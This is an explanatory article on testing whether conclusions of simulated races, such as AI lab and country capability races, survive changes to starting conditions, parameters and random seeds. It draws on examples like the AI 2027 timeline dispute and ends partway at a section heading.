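# Testing whether the conclusions of a simulated race hold when its starting conditions and parameters change

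## What is a simulated race, and what would it take for its conclusion to hold?

A simulated race is a model in which two or more competitors advance towards a goal and the outcome depends on their relative progress. The competitors may be AI companies, rival states or technologies that serve the same market. A modeller sets each competitor's starting position and the rules by which it advances, then runs the model from start to finish. Each run produces a winner and a finish date, and in some models also an estimate of the danger created during the race. Researchers build such models because most of the races they care about happen only once, and nobody can rerun them with a different leader.

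A single run of a simulated race always gives an answer, so getting one settles little. People who test models for a living find running one "just once" weird, according to *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017). They change something, perhaps the size of the lead or the form of an equation, then run the model again and check whether the conclusion still holds. A conclusion is robust if it holds across a stated set of such changes. Almost any conclusion fails under some change to the model, so calling one robust without listing the changes tested tells a reader very little.

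### A race on paper

The smallest useful example needs no computer. Lab A starts at capability level a and lab B at a lower level b. Both grow exponentially, at rates rA and rB, towards a finish F. After t years lab A stands at a·e^(rA·t), so it reaches the finish after ln(F/a)/rA years. Lab B needs ln(F/b)/rB years. B wins if its time is the shorter one, which happens when

rB/rA > ln(F/b)/ln(F/a) = 1 + ln(a/b)/ln(F/a).

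The right-hand side is the threshold for how many times faster B must grow to win. The second form shows that this threshold depends on the size of the lead, ln(a/b), relative to the length of the race, ln(F/a).

| Finish, as a multiple of A's starting level | Threshold if A starts at 1.5 times B's level | Threshold if A starts at twice B's level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.176 | 1.301 |
| 100 | 1.088 | 1.151 |
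| 1,000 | 1.059 | 1.100 |

If A starts at 1.5 times B's level and the finish is at 100 times A's starting level, B needs a growth rate a little under 9 percent higher than A's to win. If A starts at twice B's level, B needs a growth rate 15 percent higher. If A's lead stays at 1.5 but the finish is at only 10 times A's starting level, B needs a growth rate almost 18 percent higher. A lead matters less in a longer race because it is a one-time advantage, while B's faster growth compounds until someone finishes.

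The levels a and b are initial conditions, which describe the simulated world when the run begins. The rates rA and rB and the finish F are parameters, which set how the model behaves throughout the run. Multiplying a, b and F by the same amount does not change the winner, which depends on only three numbers: the lead a/b, the length F/a and the ratio of the growth rates.

Suppose the race begins at the start of 2026, with lab A at 1.5 times lab B's level and the finish at 100 times A's starting level. A grows at a rate of 1.00 a year, which multiplies its level by 2.7 every year, and B grows at 1.12, which multiplies its level by 3.1. The ratio of B's growth rate to A's is 1.12, which is above the threshold of 1.088, so B finishes first, in late June 2030, and A finishes in early August.

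### Four ways to get a different result

The two-lab race depends on structural assumptions as well as on its initial conditions and parameters. Structural assumptions are choices about the form of the model. This model assumes that growth is exponential, that neither lab learns from the other, and that what matters is which lab arrives first. It also has no randomness, so every run with the same inputs ends the same way.

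Published models have the same kinds of ingredients, but more of them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries' progress on an index of AI capability that runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every domain. The initial condition is that the follower is six months behind the leader. The parameters include a doubling of computing power every six months and a diffusion rate of 10.6 percent, which is the share of the capability gap the follower closes each month by picking up the leader's methods. The structural assumptions include a closure rule, which determines whether the danger of catastrophe ends when the first country reaches 1 or continues until both have.

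Gan's model represents chance as a hazard, the probability per month that a catastrophe happens now if it has not happened already. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole race and converts the total into a probability, so the calculation needs no random numbers. Many other simulations generate random events one by one from a starting number called the seed. Two runs with the same inputs but different seeds can produce different winners, so the modeller has to repeat the run many times to learn what is typical.

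Other fields classify uncertainty differently. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) sorts it by whether it comes from the input data or the model's design, and a starting value would presumably count as input data. *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025), which covers models that simulate a population person by person, separates uncertainty due to chance, estimated coefficients and the choice of method. For a race, separating initial conditions from parameters is useful because an observer can in principle measure a lead on the day the race begins, whereas a growth rate is a claim about future years.

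Starting conditions and parameters aren't always cleanly separated, though. Gan fits the diffusion rate and the speed of the follower's own research to the six-month lag and to a judgment that the follower would need about 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In a simplified version of the model with constant speeds, keeping the 12 months and changing the lag from four months to eight cuts diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 94 percent to 58 percent. Anyone who tests a different starting lag in such a model therefore has to say whether they kept the parameters fixed or refitted them, because those are different tests.

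"The leader is six months ahead" can describe quite different races, depending on how the lead is defined. Gan distinguishes the capability gap, which is the distance between the two on the index; the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now; and the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could halt and still be ahead. His follower has a calendar lag of six months but a catch-up time of 12 months, because diffusion weakens as the follower approaches a halted leader. In the two-lab race, the catch-up time is shorter than the calendar lag. B starts about 4.9 months behind but would catch a halted A in 4.3 months, because B grows faster and never depended on A's methods.

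### Which conclusion?

Before changing anything in a robustness test, the modeller should state the conclusion being tested. Otherwise, they could easily run a hundred variants and then report whichever statement happened to hold in all of them. Philosophers of science include the conclusion in their definition of the test. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes a procedure that starts from a model and one of its implications, varies the model, and checks whether the implication still holds.

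The choice matters because one model can support both robust and fragile conclusions. In the two-lab race with the values above, "the follower wins" and "the follower wins by the end of 2030" are both true. If both labs are slowed by a fifth, the ratio of their growth rates stays the same, so the follower, B, still wins, but it arrives in August 2031 and the second conclusion is false. The second conclusion can never be more robust than the first, because it includes the first and adds a deadline.

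If the original speeds are restored and A's lead rises from 1.5 to 2, B arrives in late September 2030, three months later than in the original run, and A wins. This delay changes the winner, although the earlier 13-month delay did not. NASA (2024), in its standard for models and simulations, treats results as robust if they do not change meaningfully under relatively slight variations in parameters. General definitions like this need care because which changes are meaningful depends on the conclusion being tested. In a race, a small shift in a finishing date can change the winner. Small changes can also combine. B still wins if either A's lead grows to 1.65 or B's growth rate falls to 1.10, but it loses if both happen. A modeller can find this interaction only by changing the two inputs together.

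A third kind of conclusion is that a policy lowers risk. The two-lab race cannot test this because it does not include risk, but Gan's model does. If both countries race, the model gives an 80 percent probability of catastrophe when the danger ends with the first arrival, and 99 percent when it lasts until both arrive. A 24-month pause by both countries lowers these figures to 7 and 79 percent. The pause therefore lowers risk under either closure rule, but it makes catastrophe unlikely only if the danger ends with the first arrival.

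Rankings of policies can be even more sensitive to assumptions. Gan compares two rules for a leader whose rival keeps racing. Both devote a quarter of the leader's computing power to safety research, but one devotes 5 percent to capability research and the other 0.85 percent. The 0.85 percent rule gives a 67 percent probability of catastrophe whether the danger ends with the first arrival or lasts until both arrive. The 5 percent rule gives 41 percent in the first case and 86 percent in the second, so which rule is better depends on this structural assumption.

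Gan's main claim is that the longer a pause lasts, the less time one country has to respond if the other cheats, because computing power keeps growing and the cheater could reach the frozen frontier sooner. In his main example, the agreement is worth its monitoring costs until month 18.9. Stretching the unrestrained race from 18 months to 36 and refitting the model moves that date only to month 19.1. The main example gives the leader half of the control after a contested race. Giving it 60 percent moves the date to month 2.9, and giving it 45 percent moves it to month 25.7. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a voluntary agreement from the start. The response time still shrinks under all these changes, but the date depends on the assumptions and should be quoted with them.

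### How wide the spread is, and what causes it

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which estimates how uncertain a prediction is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. Uncertainty analysis should come first, since an analyst has to estimate the spread before dividing it among the inputs. According to the paper, most modellers conflate the two terms, and economists often say "sensitivity analysis" when they mean a check on how far a result moves.

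The analyst gives every uncertain input a range, samples a set of values from those ranges, called a draw, and runs the model on it. The analyst then repeats this with new draws, perhaps thousands of times. Uncertainty analysis describes the resulting distribution of outcomes. If B wins in 70 percent of the draws, that share reflects the ranges the analyst chose and is not yet a probability that B will win. Sensitivity analysis traces the variation in outcomes to particular inputs, and may show that one input accounts for most of it.

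In the two-lab race, the input that matters most depends on which output is being studied. If the common pace of both labs varies by 20 percent either way, B's finishing date ranges from September 2029 to August 2031, while raising the lead from 1.5 to 2 moves it by three months. Common pace is therefore the input to study for predicting the date, but it does not affect who wins. To predict the winner, all the effort should go into measuring the lead, the distance to the finish and the ratio of the growth rates.

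### A robust conclusion can still be false

Both analyses examine only the model. Validation compares the model with the world. NASA defines it as determining how accurately a model represents the real world from the perspective of its intended uses. (Verification, which people often confuse with validation, means checking that the model meets its own specifications.) The intended uses matter because a model can be valid under one set of conditions and invalid under another, as *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues, 2026) points out. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds that validation becomes difficult when modellers define their objective poorly, which is another reason to state the conclusion first.

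Houkes and Vaesen, in *Robust!*, describe a simulated race whose robustness does not establish its validity. Saviotti and Mani had simulated competing technologies with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists use for interacting species. They found that where competition between technologies is intense, old ones disappear at least as fast as new ones enter. The result held over a range of growth rates and strengths of competition, but every run assumed that competition drives the replacement of technologies. Other models explain the spread of a technology by consumers imitating one another, and might produce rapid extinctions without competition. Varying the growth rates does not help to choose between the two explanations. Houkes and Vaesen allow that agreement among varied models adds some support for a prediction, provided there was already independent reason to believe in that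 family of models.

A race between two real companies, whose outcome is now known, illustrates the same point from the opposite direction. The research group Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the annualized revenue of OpenAI, then the leader, and Anthropic, the follower. OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the trends crossed in August 2026, at roughly $43 billion. A variant that allowed for a slowdown in Anthropic's growth from July 2025 moved the crossing to December. The follower overtook the leader in both versions, but that conclusion was easy to reach because this race has no finish line. As the finish line moves further away, the threshold in the two-lab formula falls towards 1, so without one, any follower that keeps growing faster must eventually get ahead.

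Anthropic, the follower, overtook OpenAI early. *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (Axios, 2026) reports that by mid-April 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, against about $25 billion for OpenAI. That date falls within Epoch AI's 90 percent interval of February 2026 to April 2027. The model's conclusion was right, but its assumption of a constant growth rate had already failed. The model assumed tenfold growth a year, or a factor of about 1.8 a quarter, while *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

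Even the finding that Anthropic leads depends on how each company counts revenue, a choice outside the equations. You and Bye note that when customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only the share it receives from the platform, while Anthropic counts the full price. This inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. The difference could matter a good deal to the $5 billion gap in April, and probably less to the gap in late August, when You and Bye put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at just over $40 billion. Changing the growth rates would not have revealed this problem, because it lies in what the two revenue figures measure.

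## How much does the starting position decide?

Raising lab A's lead from 1.5 to 2 changed the winner of the two-lab race. In another model, the same change might have no effect or determine everything that follows, depending on whether feedbacks make it easier or harder for the leader to get further ahead. A starting difference can fade, persist, grow, or determine which of several end states the run reaches. A modeller should find out which of these applies before trying to measure the starting position more precisely, because the extra precision makes little difference in some cases.

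### Leads that fade and leads that last

Suppose the leader's own research is faster than the follower's by a constant amount s, while the follower closes a share k of the gap per month by copying the leader's methods. The gap g then changes at the rate dg/dt = s − kg, which gives

g(t) = s/k + (g₀ − s/k)·e^(−kt).

The starting gap g₀ appears only in the second term, which shrinks over time. Two runs with different starting gaps therefore converge on the same gap, s/k, though the leader may stay ahead forever.

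How much of the difference between two starting gaps remains at the end of a race depends on k and the length of the race. If k is 0.106 a month, the value of Gan's diffusion rate, the difference halves in about six and a half months. About 15 percent of it remains after 18 months, the length of Gan's unrestrained race. If the race finished in six months, more than half would remain.

Without copying, a lead persists if both labs grow at the same rate. If both labs in the two-lab race grew at a rate of 1.00 a year, A would always be 1.5 times as capable as B and would reach any given level 4.9 months earlier. The absolute gap would still grow, from 0.5 when A is at 1.5 and B at 1 to 50 when A is at 150 and B at 100. The calendar lag is the measure to use for conclusions about arrival dates.

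### Errors that grow

Some models amplify even tiny differences. In *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (1963), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz studied three equations for a simplified layer of fluid heated from below. The equations contain no randomness, and their solutions stay within a bounded region. Yet two runs that start almost identically drift apart until they are no more alike than two states picked at random from that region. This behaviour is called chaos. While the difference is still small, it grows on average as

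e(t) = e₀·exp(λt),

where e₀ is the initial error and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is its growth rate. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches some tolerance E, which takes ln(E/e₀)/λ. Measuring the start a thousand times more accurately divides e₀ by 1,000 and adds ln(1,000)/λ, or 6.9/λ, to the forecast time. At the parameter values Lorenz used, λ is about 0.9, so the gain is 7.6 units of the model's time.

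A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings, so if errors double every month, measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about ten months. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another ten. Nobody is likely to achieve even the first improvement when measuring an AI lab's capability.

Averages are often stable even in a chaotic system. In Lorenz's system, the long-run share of time a solution spends in each part of the region is the same for almost every starting point. A chaotic race model could likewise give a stable share of wins over many nearby starts, even if it could not predict the winner from a measured start.

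An error can grow exponentially in a model that isn't chaotic. In the two-lab race, for example, an error in B's starting level grows exponentially in absolute terms but stays the same proportion of B's level. Overestimating that level by 10 percent makes B's predicted finish one month too early, whether the race lasts three years or thirty. To tell such a model from a chaotic one, a modeller can run it twice from almost the same start and compare the runs in the units of the conclusion, such as months of arrival time.

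### Early luck that locks in

Chance can turn a small lead into a permanent one. The standard illustration is the Pólya urn. An urn holds two red balls and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes that colour more likely to be drawn next time, so early draws matter much more than late ones.

The share of red balls eventually settles, but at a different value in each run. From a start of two red and one blue, the chance of exactly k reds in the first n draws is 2(k + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Because this chance is proportional to k + 1, the final red share x has probability density 2x between 0 and 1. The chance that red, the early leader, ends with more than half is therefore 1 − (1/2)², or 0.75, so it loses its lead in about one run out of four.

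| Red and blue balls at the start | Chance that red is ahead in the long run |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.81 |
| 20 and 10 | 0.97 |

The last three rows have the same 2-to-1 ratio, but the chances differ because a new ball changes the proportions less in a fuller urn. A modeller who enters only the ratio omits the number of balls, which is also part of the starting position. Averaging over runs also hides how individual runs develop. From any of those three starts, the average share of red is always two thirds, although hardly any single run ends there.

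The economist W. Brian Arthur described a stricter kind of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two kinds of buyers, one preferring technology A and the other B, arrive in random order, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. While the technologies are nearly level, buyers choose the one they prefer, and the lead shifts at random. Once one technology is far enough ahead, both kinds of buyers choose it, and its rival gains no more customers.

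Suppose both kinds of buyers are equally common and a lead of ten adopters is enough for lock-in. If technology A starts d adopters ahead, its chance of winning the market is (d + 10)/20. Its chance is 50 percent from an even start, 55 percent with a lead of one, 75 percent with a lead of five and 100 percent with a lead of ten. The lead raises A's chance even if neither technology is better. Since A loses some runs from almost every start, "A wins" is a poor conclusion to test. A modeller can instead check how often A wins from a given start, such as three quarters of runs when it starts five ahead.

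### Tipping points

In other models, the starting position decides the outcome and chance has little effect. An unstable state divides the possible starting positions into groups, each leading to a different end state. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes such a contest between working with AI and working without it. Each simulated worker has a skill between 0 and 1. The payoff from working without AI equals the worker's skill, while the payoff from working with AI is a fixed benefit b, the same for every worker. Skill rises towards 1 with practice and erodes towards 0 with reliance on AI. Workers occasionally look at a randomly chosen peer and may copy that peer's way of working, with a higher probability if the peer's payoff is higher.

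Let x be the share of workers who use AI, m the average skill of those who don't, and b the payoff from AI-assisted work. Adoption changes at a rate proportional to x(1 − x)(b − m), so it rises whenever b exceeds the average payoff of non-users, which equals m. Workers who give up AI return with eroded skills, which lowers m and makes AI more attractive to everyone else. With b at 0.6 and Lambiotte's default speeds, there are two stable end states. Either nobody uses AI and everyone is fully skilled, or everyone uses AI and nobody has any skill left. An unstable balance lies between them, at 59 percent adoption and an average skill of 0.41.

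A population that starts above 59 percent adoption does not always end with everyone using AI. Lambiotte started populations at 70 percent adoption with an average skill of 0.6, and only some of them ended that way. The outcome depended on how skill was divided between AI users and non-users. In these runs, a share pH of non-users and a share pA of AI users start fully skilled, and the rest start with no skill. The boundary between the two outcomes lies close to pH = 1.13 − 0.80·pA.

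If all the non-users and 43 percent of the AI users are skilled, the population gives up AI, because the share of non-users who are skilled (pH) is 1, above the boundary value of 0.79. If 40 percent of the non-users and 69 percent of the AI users are skilled, the overall skilled share is still 60 percent, but pH is 0.4, below the boundary value of 0.58, and everyone ends up using AI. A skilled non-user affects the outcome about three times as much as a skilled AI user, whose skill keeps eroding until they stop using AI.

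Lambiotte also measured how much of the starting state a forecaster needs to know. Across 8,820 runs that started at 70 percent adoption, always guessing the more common outcome was right 71.4 percent of the time. Using the population's average skill raised this to 85.6 percent. Equations that tracked adoption and each group's average skill reached 87.8 percent. Adding the spread of skills within the groups raised accuracy to 96.7 percent, about as good as running the simulation repeatedly from the same start and guessing the majority result. The remaining errors come from chance near the boundary.

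A race between labs could have the same problem. A follower six months behind might have a strong research staff or might depend on copying, and these two kinds of follower could fare very differently if the leader stopped publishing. Varying only the size of the lead would not show this difference.

The boundary also moves with the parameters. If the skills of AI users erode at half the default speed, the unstable balance shifts from 59 to 71 percent adoption, and at double the speed it falls to 48 percent. A temporary change can also move a population across the boundary. In a version where workers occasionally switch at random, Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2 and then restored it. After 15 time units of the higher benefit, all 20 runs returned to low adoption. After 16 units, 30 percent stayed at high adoption, and after 17 all of them did. If workers reconsider their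 use of AI about once a week, the difference between 15 and 17 units is two weeks in about four months.

Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The two stable ends still exist under other rules for copying peers, but the exact thresholds change.

### When the start hardly matters

Sometimes varying the starting positions barely changes the result. This may be reassuring, as when an initial gap fades over time. It may also mean that the equations give nearly the same answer for any start, including starts for which that answer is absurd.

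The best-known case comes from AI 2027, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of its supporting models forecast when the leading company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured the trend in time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. The simpler version of the forecasting model extended that trend.

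Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, told Filan (2026), in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that the original model gave 45 percent weight to exponential growth, 45 percent to superexponential growth and 10 percent to something slower. In the superexponential case, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings take

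4.5·(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 45·(1 − 0.9^n) months.

| Doublings needed | Months at a constant pace | Months if each doubling takes 10 percent less time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 50 | 225 | 45 |

However many doublings the AI needs, the total never exceeds 45 months. Solving for the horizon at time t, in months, gives H(t) = H₀·(1 − t/45)^(−6.58), which goes to infinity at t = 45. The starting horizon H₀ multiplies the whole curve, but it has no effect on the date when the curve becomes infinite. That date is the first doubling time divided by the shrinkage, 4.5/0.1. (The model measured progress in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and added a speed-up from AI doing AI research. Neither changes the basic point.)

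A run that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes keeps a horizon 60 billion times as long as that of a run that starts at 15 nanoseconds, for as long as both are finite. The lower run's horizon is about 19 minutes after 44 months and infinite one month later. The arrival dates are close only because the curve is nearly vertical by then.

Lifland told Filan that an AI better than the best humans at essentially every task would succeed at tasks of almost any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point for an AI to get that good. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because planning and correcting mistakes carry over from one long task to another. The pseudonymous writer titotal doubts this, partly because an AI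 has far fewer tutorials to learn from for long tasks than for short ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI, replies in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that anyone who can reliably sustain an effort for a year has solved most of the inherent difficulty of sustaining it for ten.

Even if Lifland is right about infinity, his argument doesn't give a date. The date depends on the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. With the same first doubling, a 5 percent reduction puts infinity 90 months away, and a 15 percent reduction puts it 30 months away. Lifland said the team had chosen 10 percent crudely, because it seemed roughly reasonable, and had put no uncertainty on it.

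### The dispute over 15 nanoseconds

In June 2025, the physicist titotal published a long critique of the model, pointing out that the date of infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. titotal also reported a test in which a reader lowered that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and left the other inputs alone. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. Mowshowitz notes that the altered model still gave a 5.8 percent chance of a superhuman coder in 2025, which is not credible for an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks.

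Lifland at first answered that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 looked like very different results. He had a point, since the full model did respond to its starting value. But the response probably came from the draws that didn't use the superexponential curve, because those draws needed about 36 extra doublings. The superexponential draws, 45 percent of the total, still gave early dates, so the peak of the distribution didn't move. Lifland later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low.

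In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project accepts the algebra but objects to the test. It argues that if doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, a less capable AI should start with slower doublings. Anyone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, so that the doubling time at a 15-minute horizon stays the same. This shifts the whole curve to the right. By the same reasoning, forecasters who already had AI with a 100-year horizon could not move the start back to 15 minutes and keep their current doubling time, because they would have seen doublings speed up along the way.

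The correction is very large for extreme starts. The response uses a start of one millisecond and a doubling time of five months at 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the first doubling from one millisecond would take 40 months, and the time to reach infinity would rise from about four years to more than 33. As with Gan's six-month lag, the choice is between keeping the parameters fixed and refitting them to the new start.

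The choice also matters within a believable range. Mowshowitz thinks one could argue for a true starting horizon of a few minutes, but not for 15 seconds. For example, the starting horizon could be 3.75 minutes, a quarter of the model's 15 minutes, and a superhuman coder could need a horizon 15 doublings above 15 minutes, or about four working years. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the lower start delays arrival by 1.8 months. If the whole curve shifts as the response recommends, the delay is 10.6 months.

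The response gives a sensible rule for changing the start, but the published model did not include it. An ordinary sweep of the model's starting horizon would therefore have made the forecast look much more robust than it was. Mowshowitz considers the flaw irrelevant to the original forecast, which always began at 15 minutes, and would fix it by keeping the superexponential effect switched off until horizons reach minutes. He also recommends playing with a model until it produces a stupid result and then working out why. Doing so here showed that the forecast depended heavily on the shrinkage, which has little evidence to support it.

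Lifland later tried to estimate the shrinkage from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 30 percent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the shrinkage is constant, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 7 percent and after 15 months at 30 percent. Lifland doesn't treat these estimates as strong evidence, and the group's later model uses a median of 8 percent.

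### How to sweep starting states

The modeller should first list everything that has a value when the run starts, including quantities that are usually averaged together. For Lambiotte's populations, that means listing the skills of users and non-users separately. For a race between labs, the list might include computing power, staff and access to the rival's methods as well as capability. Some simulations avoid having to justify their starting values by running a warm-up. Lambiotte let the population settle for 300 time units before temporarily raising the benefit of AI. A race usually has no settled state to reach, so its starting values need evidence.

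Each value then gets a range that reflects how well it was measured, on a stated date and by a stated method. Extreme values such as 15 nanoseconds belong in a separate test. They can expose a fault in the equations, but they don't reflect the uncertainty in the real start, and including them in the main sweep would distort its results. Each change is often worth running twice, once with the parameters fixed and once with them refitted to the new start.

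Swapping which competitor starts ahead separates the advantage of the head start from a competitor's other advantages. In the two-lab race, B wins from behind with a growth rate of 1.12 against A's 1.00. If the labs exchange starting levels and keep their growth rates, B wins again, by a larger margin. If B's growth rate is only 1.05, A wins from the original start and B wins after the swap, so the starting position decides the race. In a model with random events, the modeller should use the same random seeds for the original and swapped runs, so that the same chance events occur in both.

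A symmetric start is mainly a check on the code. Two competitors with the same starting values and parameters should tie, or each win about half of the runs if chance is involved. If one keeps winning more often, the program probably gives it an advantage, perhaps by always letting it move first. The timing of updates can also affect the results. In Lambiotte's simulations, all workers update at once, which biases adoption by about 0.01 with a time step of 0.1 and 0.002 with a step of 0.02. If the competitors have different parameters, an equal start isolates the effect of those differences.

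Finally, the modeller can vary two starting quantities together and map which start leads to which end. This is the map for the two-lab race when B grows 12 percent faster than A:

| A's starting lead over B | Finish at 10 times A's level | Finish at 100 times A's level | Finish at 1,000 times A's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | B wins | B wins | B wins |
| 1.5 | A wins | B wins | B wins |
| 2.0 | A wins | A wins | B wins |
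| 2.5 | A wins | A wins | A wins |

When the model includes chance, each cell records the share of runs that reach each outcome, and the boundary between outcomes becomes a band. Lambiotte's main map has 441 starting points with 20 runs at each, and a fitted curve locates the line where the two outcomes are equally likely. Using ten times as many workers made the band four to five times narrower but moved its centre by less than 0.01, which suggests that the boundary is a property of the model rather than a result of the population size.

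The distance from the measured start to the boundary is more useful than the share of the map that each competitor wins, which, like a share of draws, is not a probability. In the middle column, the boundary lies at a lead over B of 100^0.12, or about 1.74. B therefore wins if the measured lead of 1.5 is correct, but would lose if the true lead were 16 percent larger.

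## How many runs separate chance from cause?

In Arthur's market for two technologies, a head start of one adopter raises technology A's chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent. Suppose a modeller runs the model once with the head start and once without, using different seeds. Both runs end the same way half the time. The head start seems to help in 27.5 percent of all pairs and to hurt in 22.5 percent. One run per condition is therefore barely better than a coin toss at showing the direction of the effect, and it gives no idea of the size. Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that small improvements claimed from single runs often fall within the normal variation between runs.

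### The error of a win rate

Score each run 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, and let p be A's true chance of winning in the model. The average score is p. A single score differs from that average by 1 − p with probability p, and by p with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of wins in n runs has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the wins by n gives the win rate, which has variance p(1 − p)/n and standard error

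√(p(1 − p)/n).

The Monte Carlo error of the win rate is the uncertainty that comes from using a finite number of runs. In about 95 percent of cases, the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true win probability, p. If two conditions use separate seeds, the margin on the difference between their win rates is about 1.4 times as large as the margin on either rate alone.

| Runs per condition | 95 percent margin on a win rate near 50 percent | Margin on the difference between two such rates |
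|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 25 points |
| 100 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 4 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1.4 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The formula also requires the runs to be independent, so each needs its own stream of random numbers. *Model-independent comparison of simulation output* (2015) warns against using the run number as the seed.

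Lambiotte ran the simulation 20 times from each starting point, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points near the boundary. The fitted curve is more precise because it uses all 8,820 runs. After 15 time units of higher benefit, none of his 20 runs stayed at high adoption. The true chance of staying there could still be as high as 14 percent, because an outcome with that chance would be absent from about one in twenty sets of 20 runs.

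Estimating the probability of a rare outcome, such as a catastrophe, takes many more runs if the margin of error must be small relative to that probability. Estimating a 50 percent chance to within a twentieth of its value takes about 1,500 runs, while a 1 percent chance takes about 152,000. For a predator-prey model, *SPSC* (2019) gives a requirement of 3,600 runs at conventional settings and about 7.2 million for a relative error of 0.5 percent. Repeating the runs for every draw of the inputs multiplies the total by the number of draws.

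More runs reduce only the Monte Carlo error. If a growth rate is wrong, 10,000 runs give a precise estimate of the win rate under that wrong growth rate.

### Matched seeds

A modeller can often measure the difference between two versions of a race much more precisely than the table suggests. If X and Y are the outcomes of the two versions, then

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2Cov(X, Y).

The covariance of X and Y is zero when the two versions use separate seeds. Using the same seeds in both, a technique called common random numbers, gives X and Y the same chance events. They then tend to rise and fall together, which makes the covariance positive and their difference less variable.

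Suppose the same sequence of buyers arrives in both versions of Arthur's market. With the extra adopter, A then wins every run that it wins from the even start, plus another 5 percent of all runs. The covariance between the two outcomes is 0.225, which reduces the variance of their difference from 0.4975 to 0.0475. Measuring the five-point effect to within one point takes about 19,000 pairs of runs with separate seeds, but only about 1,800 with matched seeds.

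Matching works here because each buyer uses one random number in both versions. It can fail when the changed input alters how many random numbers the program uses. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two people exposed to a disease. The program uses one random number to decide whether person 1 catches it. If person 1 does, the program uses a second number to set the incubation time, and person 2 gets the third. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and person 2 gets the second number. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore make person 2 ill, although nothing in the model connects them. A race model would have the same fault if each breakthrough used an extra random number to set its size. A policy that prevented one breakthrough would then change which random numbers every lab gets from that point on.

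In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) compared health models that merely reused the seed with versions that matched every random decision. In a model of severe bleeding after childbirth, full matching cut the number of runs needed for a given precision 38-fold when a treatment package had 10 percent coverage. At 90 percent coverage, the reduction was only threefold, because the simulations with and without the package had less in common. In a model of HIV prevention, the reduction in runs needed to estimate infections averted fell from 24-fold after five years to 1.4-fold after 50. Matching therefore helps most when the change being tested is small and the simulated race is short.

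Failed matching invalidates claims about individual runs, such as "the pause changed the winner in run 12", but it doesn't bias the averages, since each version still produces the right distribution of outcomes. When Klein and colleagues only reused the seed, the prevention programme appeared to cause infections in many runs of the HIV model, compared with very few under full matching.

To detect the fault, Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo, such as a vaccine that uses random numbers but has no effect. If the placebo changes the results, the matching is broken, though unchanged results don't prove that the matching works. To fix the fault, they suggest computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, so that skipping one event doesn't change the random numbers for the others. In a race, the label might be "lab B, breakthrough, March 2028". The modeller still has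 to decide which events count as the same. If a policy moves a star researcher from lab A to lab B, for example, the random numbers for the researcher's breakthroughs could stay with lab A or move with the researcher.

### The classroom that changed between runs

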